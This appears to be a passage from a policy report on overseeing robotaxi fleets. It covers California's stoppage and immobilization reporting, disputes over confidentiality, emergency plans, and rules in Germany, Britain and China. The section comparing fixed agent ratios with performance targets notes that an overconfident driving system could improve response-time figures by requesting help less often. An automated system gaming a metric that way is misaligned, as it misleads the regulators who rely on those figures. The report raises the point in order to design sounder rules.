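Police officers can now issue a notice when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice must confirm that the automated technology was engaged, but it need not record whether a remote agent had advised the car. The DMV would have to ask the company about that separately.

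### Two ways to count a stuck car

California has two reporting systems for cars that get stuck, and they can give very different pictures of the same evening.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) created stoppage reports. Driverless passenger mileage had grown from under 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022 to more than two million in the spring of 2024, but companies were still reporting incidents only as quarterly totals. The commission wanted individual records with times and places, partly because minor incidents might give early warning of serious ones.

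The DMV counts "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. If a remote agent's answer gets the car moving again, the stop does not count, however long it lasted.

At most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the power cut would have counted as immobilizations, because the cars drove on by themselves in the other cases. A regulator who saw only the DMV's figure would have missed nearly all of the evidence that agents were overloaded. The form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a way the stop may have ended, although the definition of immobilization appears to exclude such cases.

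The DMV requires more useful details about the stops it does count. Companies must report each stop's duration and location, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or fire station, stood on rail tracks, or was within 50 metres of another stuck car from the same fleet. The last detail could reveal clusters of stuck cars that a list of individual stops would hide. But companies in commercial service report only quarterly, which is too late to help anyone manage a cluster as it happens.

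### The dispute over secrecy

The CPUC said it introduced stoppage reports to "inform public understanding" of service interruptions (CPUC (2024)). But companies can claim confidentiality and submit a second copy for the public. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* instructs them to replace each confidential entry in that copy with "REDACTED". As a result, San Francisco doesn't know where Waymo's stoppages during the power cut happened or how long they lasted. It knows how many there were because Waymo volunteered the total.

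Axios reported that Waymo has claimed trade secrecy. Waymo has also objected since September 2024 that the definition includes stops in which a car may not have needed help. The city proposes that its staff and the companies review the records together.

SFMTA argues that the basic facts of a stoppage on a public road should be disclosed by default, and wants the commission to decide in advance which types of data companies may withhold. It points out that companies such as Uber and Lyft have fought over similar claims to withhold data for more than a decade. If each quarterly report leads to its own legal dispute, a city may get the data too late to use it.

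The companies have a reasonable case for protecting some details. A complete map of stops by hour could help a rival work out where a fleet is busiest, and people easily misread raw totals, as SFCTA did after the power cut. But an emergency planner mainly needs the location, time and duration of each stop, and whether other cars were stuck nearby. None of this reveals how the software works. Publishing it after a few months would also make it less useful to competitors, and the city could receive it sooner under a confidentiality agreement.

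### Emergency plans that grow with the fleet

San Francisco wants state regulators to require an emergency plan from every robotaxi company, with requirements that increase as the fleet and service area grow. Companies would consult local agencies on their draft plans, give them stoppage data, rehearse the plans with them and update the plans as they expand. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, wrote that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending.

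A commercial permit from the DMV does not expire. The company needs approval to add a new area, type of road or vehicle model, extend its operating hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, but not to enlarge its fleet. It could grow from 100 cars to 1,000 in the same city without a new application. Growth on roughly that scale turned Waymo's confirmation requests from a precaution into a bottleneck.

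This is harder to fix because the two state agencies divide the work. In November 2025, a month before the power cut, the DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area in California. San Diego's transit agency then protested to the CPUC that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the power cut as an example. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of their review because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads. Staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and they approved the expansion in August 2026.

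Each decision followed the rules, but the DMV had finished its review before the power cut, and CPUC staff could not consider most of the outage's implications afterwards. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published that September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not secrecy about stoppages or emergency plans.

### Federal oversight

NHTSA regulates vehicles and leaves the licensing of drivers and services largely to the states. It does not certify remote agents or approve a company's staffing. It relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls, which it uses once something has gone wrong. California has copied the June 2025 version of NHTSA's crash reporting order into its own rules, so companies would have to keep reporting to the state even if NHTSA withdrew the order.

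In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a national programme that would have given it more information about automated fleets in advance, partly through independent assessments. Participation would have been voluntary, so companies could have avoided the scrutiny. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. That would bring federal law closer to California's approach, but a safety case covers remote staff well only if the law requires it to.

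### Germany, Britain and China

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, assigns every driverless vehicle a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue by itself, it must propose a manoeuvre and supply the data that the supervisor needs to judge it. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and must not carry it out if it would endanger people. German law therefore requires a kind of check that American companies describe as a feature of their systems.

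German law also requires the supervisor to contact passengers promptly once a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. It sets no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor. A separate regulation requires an extended check of each vehicle, including its sensors, before the day's service and a full inspection every 90 days. Germany therefore regulates depot work much more closely than California's rules on automated vehicles do.

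Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed company, the operator, to take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during journeys without a driver. The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and ministers can set its detailed duties in regulations. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

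The Act also creates permits for passenger services. A service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, and ministers must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities it is likely to affect. San Francisco and San Diego have no such power to refuse a service. Britain also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

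China is the clearest example of a fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Its transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 allow a fully automated taxi to operate with a remote safety officer instead of one on board if the city government agrees. Each remote officer may be responsible for no more than three vehicles. These officers have a broader job than Waymo's agents, who wait for requests, so the ratio cannot be applied directly to Waymo.

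### A fixed ratio or a performance requirement

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting people and cars. The company cannot improve the result by choosing a favourable definition of a request, and the rule puts spare staff on duty before anything goes wrong. For the fleet of 400 cars in the earlier queueing example, a limit of three vehicles per agent would mean 134 agents on duty. If 100 cars stopped at dark junctions in the same minute, all of them would reach an agent immediately.

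On an ordinary day, however, those 134 agents would be busy only 9% of the time, and long idle periods make it harder to stay alert. Waymo would have needed 1,000 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, when it had about 70. A looser ratio would cost less but protect small fleets poorly, because they need more agents per car.

A performance requirement sets the result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require that when a quarter of the cars request help at once, none waits more than a minute. The 400-car fleet could comply in several ways.

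| How the company prepares | Requests in the surge | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| It only adds staff | 100 | 56 |
| The ADS handles half of the junctions itself | 50 | 31 |
| One answer serves four cars at the same junction | 25 | 19 |

*The figures assume one minute per request and 12 agents' worth of ordinary work.*

The best argument for regulating performance, rather than fixing the ratio of remote agents to cars, is that it rewards engineers who prevent requests for assistance. Under a fixed ratio, a company needs the same number of agents for a given fleet however good its cars are.

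A response-time target can be manipulated. Agents under time pressure may approve a path before checking it properly, and an overconfident ADS would improve the figures by requesting help less often. A better target would combine how long a car blocks a lane with whether the agents' answers were right. A car that cleared a junction safely without help would then count as a success.

Regulators also need to test how a company handles a surge in requests, because its average on quiet days is a poor guide to how it would cope with a blackout. In a drill, the company's regular agents could answer simulated requests while extra staff looked after the real cars. Performance requirements are the better long-term choice if regulators can run such drills and inspect the records. Until a company passes a drill, a cautious ratio of agents to cars would be a sensible default, and the chance to move off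 it would give the company a reason to share its data.

### Controllers that the rules barely reach

Software engineers have the most freedom relative to the harm they can do. In California, a new release does not by itself require the DMV's approval, even if it changes how every car treats school buses. Requiring approval for each release would be a mistake, because the department has 30 business days just to decide whether an application is complete, and Waymo needed only 12 days to roll out its school bus fix. A notice before each major release, describing what it changes and how the company will watch for new faults, would give regulators some information without delaying repairs.

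Managers have to explain how they set staffing levels, but no rule specifies when they must withdraw cars because agents are falling behind. The DMV can order a company to reduce its fleet, but probably not within the hour or so that mattered on 20 December.

Depot staff work under older rules written for vehicles with human drivers. The CPUC requires a 19-point inspection of passenger vehicles, and the examples in its September proposal include windscreen wipers, mirrors and the mechanism that adjusts the driver's seat. The fleet maintenance section of the DMV's safety case "may include" how a company tracks damage and returns cars to service, whereas the description of remote assistance "shall include" its listed items. California's rules on automated vehicles set no qualifications for workers who calibrate sensors.

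The DMV counts customer support as part of remote operations, but its training and licence requirements apply only to remote drivers and assistants. The CPUC requires a "timely and complete response" to passengers but sets no deadline, so passengers are not entitled to an answer within 30 seconds, as firefighters are, even in a medical emergency.
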